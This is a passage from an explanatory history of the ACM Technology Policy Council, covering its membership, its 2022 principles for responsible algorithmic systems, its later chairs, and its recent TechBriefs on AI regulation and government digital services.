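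The committee said its own membership "trends older, Western, academic, male, and white". It gave priority to recruiting from more countries because the series is for a worldwide audience and attempts to make its content international had produced mixed results. The founding Council's narrow membership had evidently persisted in this part of its work. This could affect the committee's advice as well as its image. For instance, a bulletin on digital services might assume reliable electricity or a working data protection agency. Members had served indefinitely, but the committee planned to introduce fixed terms, which would at least create regular vacancies.

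### Principles for algorithms and generative AI

The Council could also take positions openly, as the regional committees did. In 2022 it issued a Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems. Jeanna Matthews, a founding member of the Council, was a lead author. Matthews explained in an interview with ACM (2023) that the statement expanded the American committee's seven principles of 2017. It kept the requirements that organisations explain automated decisions, give people a way to challenge them and allow audits. It added principles on legitimacy, competency, minimising harm and limiting environmental impact.

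Legitimacy is the most important addition, because the older requirements mainly help people examine a system that already exists. For example, a company could explain and audit software that predicts which employees will join a union, and still have no legitimate reason to build it. But deciding what is legitimate takes more than technical expertise, so this principle involves the Council more in moral and political judgement.

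Matthews said that people had used the 2017 statement "countless times" to start conversations with legislators, and that engineers had cited it when asking their employers to invest in responsible design. She gave no examples, but the European Commission's scientific advisers did cite the 2017 principles, which gives her claim some support. She expected the 2022 statement to be equally useful. In 2023 the Council added principles for generative AI and published a TechBrief on the subject.

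### Later chairs and Kisselburgh's continuing posts

Hendler led the Council until 2024. ACM lists Virginia Dignum, who studies AI ethics at Umeå University in Sweden, as chair for 2024–25 and as co-chair for 2025–26 with Matthews, who had been vice chair for a year. According to ACM, Jody Westby succeeded Shapiro at the TechBriefs committee for 2024–25, and Larry Medsker, a member of that committee since 2020, chaired USTPC from 2023 to 2025.

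Kisselburgh held the title of past chair of the Council from 2021 to 2025, a year longer than Hendler's term. She also served on the ACM Policy Award Committee, as a member from 2019 to 2023 and as chair in 2024–25. She therefore stayed involved in ACM's policy work after her term as chair, but holding these posts doesn't mean she wrote what the Council published in those years.

### Recent work

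The regional committees continued to advise their own governments. Between December 2023 and April 2024, USTPC sent American agencies comments on the government's use of AI, secure software design and privacy impact assessments, according to ACM. Europe TPC's 2025 recommendations covered the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, climate disclosure under the AI Act and greener data centres, according to ACM's member newsletter (ACM, 2025). The recommendations on disclosure continue an argument from the first TechBrief, that governments can't hold computing to climate targets without measuring its emissions.

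On 30 October 2025 Europe TPC went further and proposed a fundamental rethinking of AI regulation in Europe. It argued that existing EU rules were insufficient for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, according to AIwire's *ACM*. Five years earlier the same committee had declined to say whether governments should deploy contact tracing apps. The subjects differ, but in calling for new regulation the committee went beyond supplying facts for others to weigh.

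A week earlier, the Council had released a TechBrief on government digital transformation, the move of public services online. According to ACM (2025), the brief argues that governments urgently need to finish the transition they began when the web arrived, modernising their infrastructure and adding safeguards as they do so. It calls for transparency and accountability, especially where public services use AI. ACM was considering explainable AI and automatic speech recognition as topics for later TechBriefs.

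In February 2026 the Council published a TechBrief on AI with a longer white paper, which lets authors write beyond the four-page format. The white paper is meant to help governments decide which approach suits their own national needs and social goals. It is closer to the purpose ACM announced in 2019 than the climate TechBrief was, because it leaves the choice of goals to governments.
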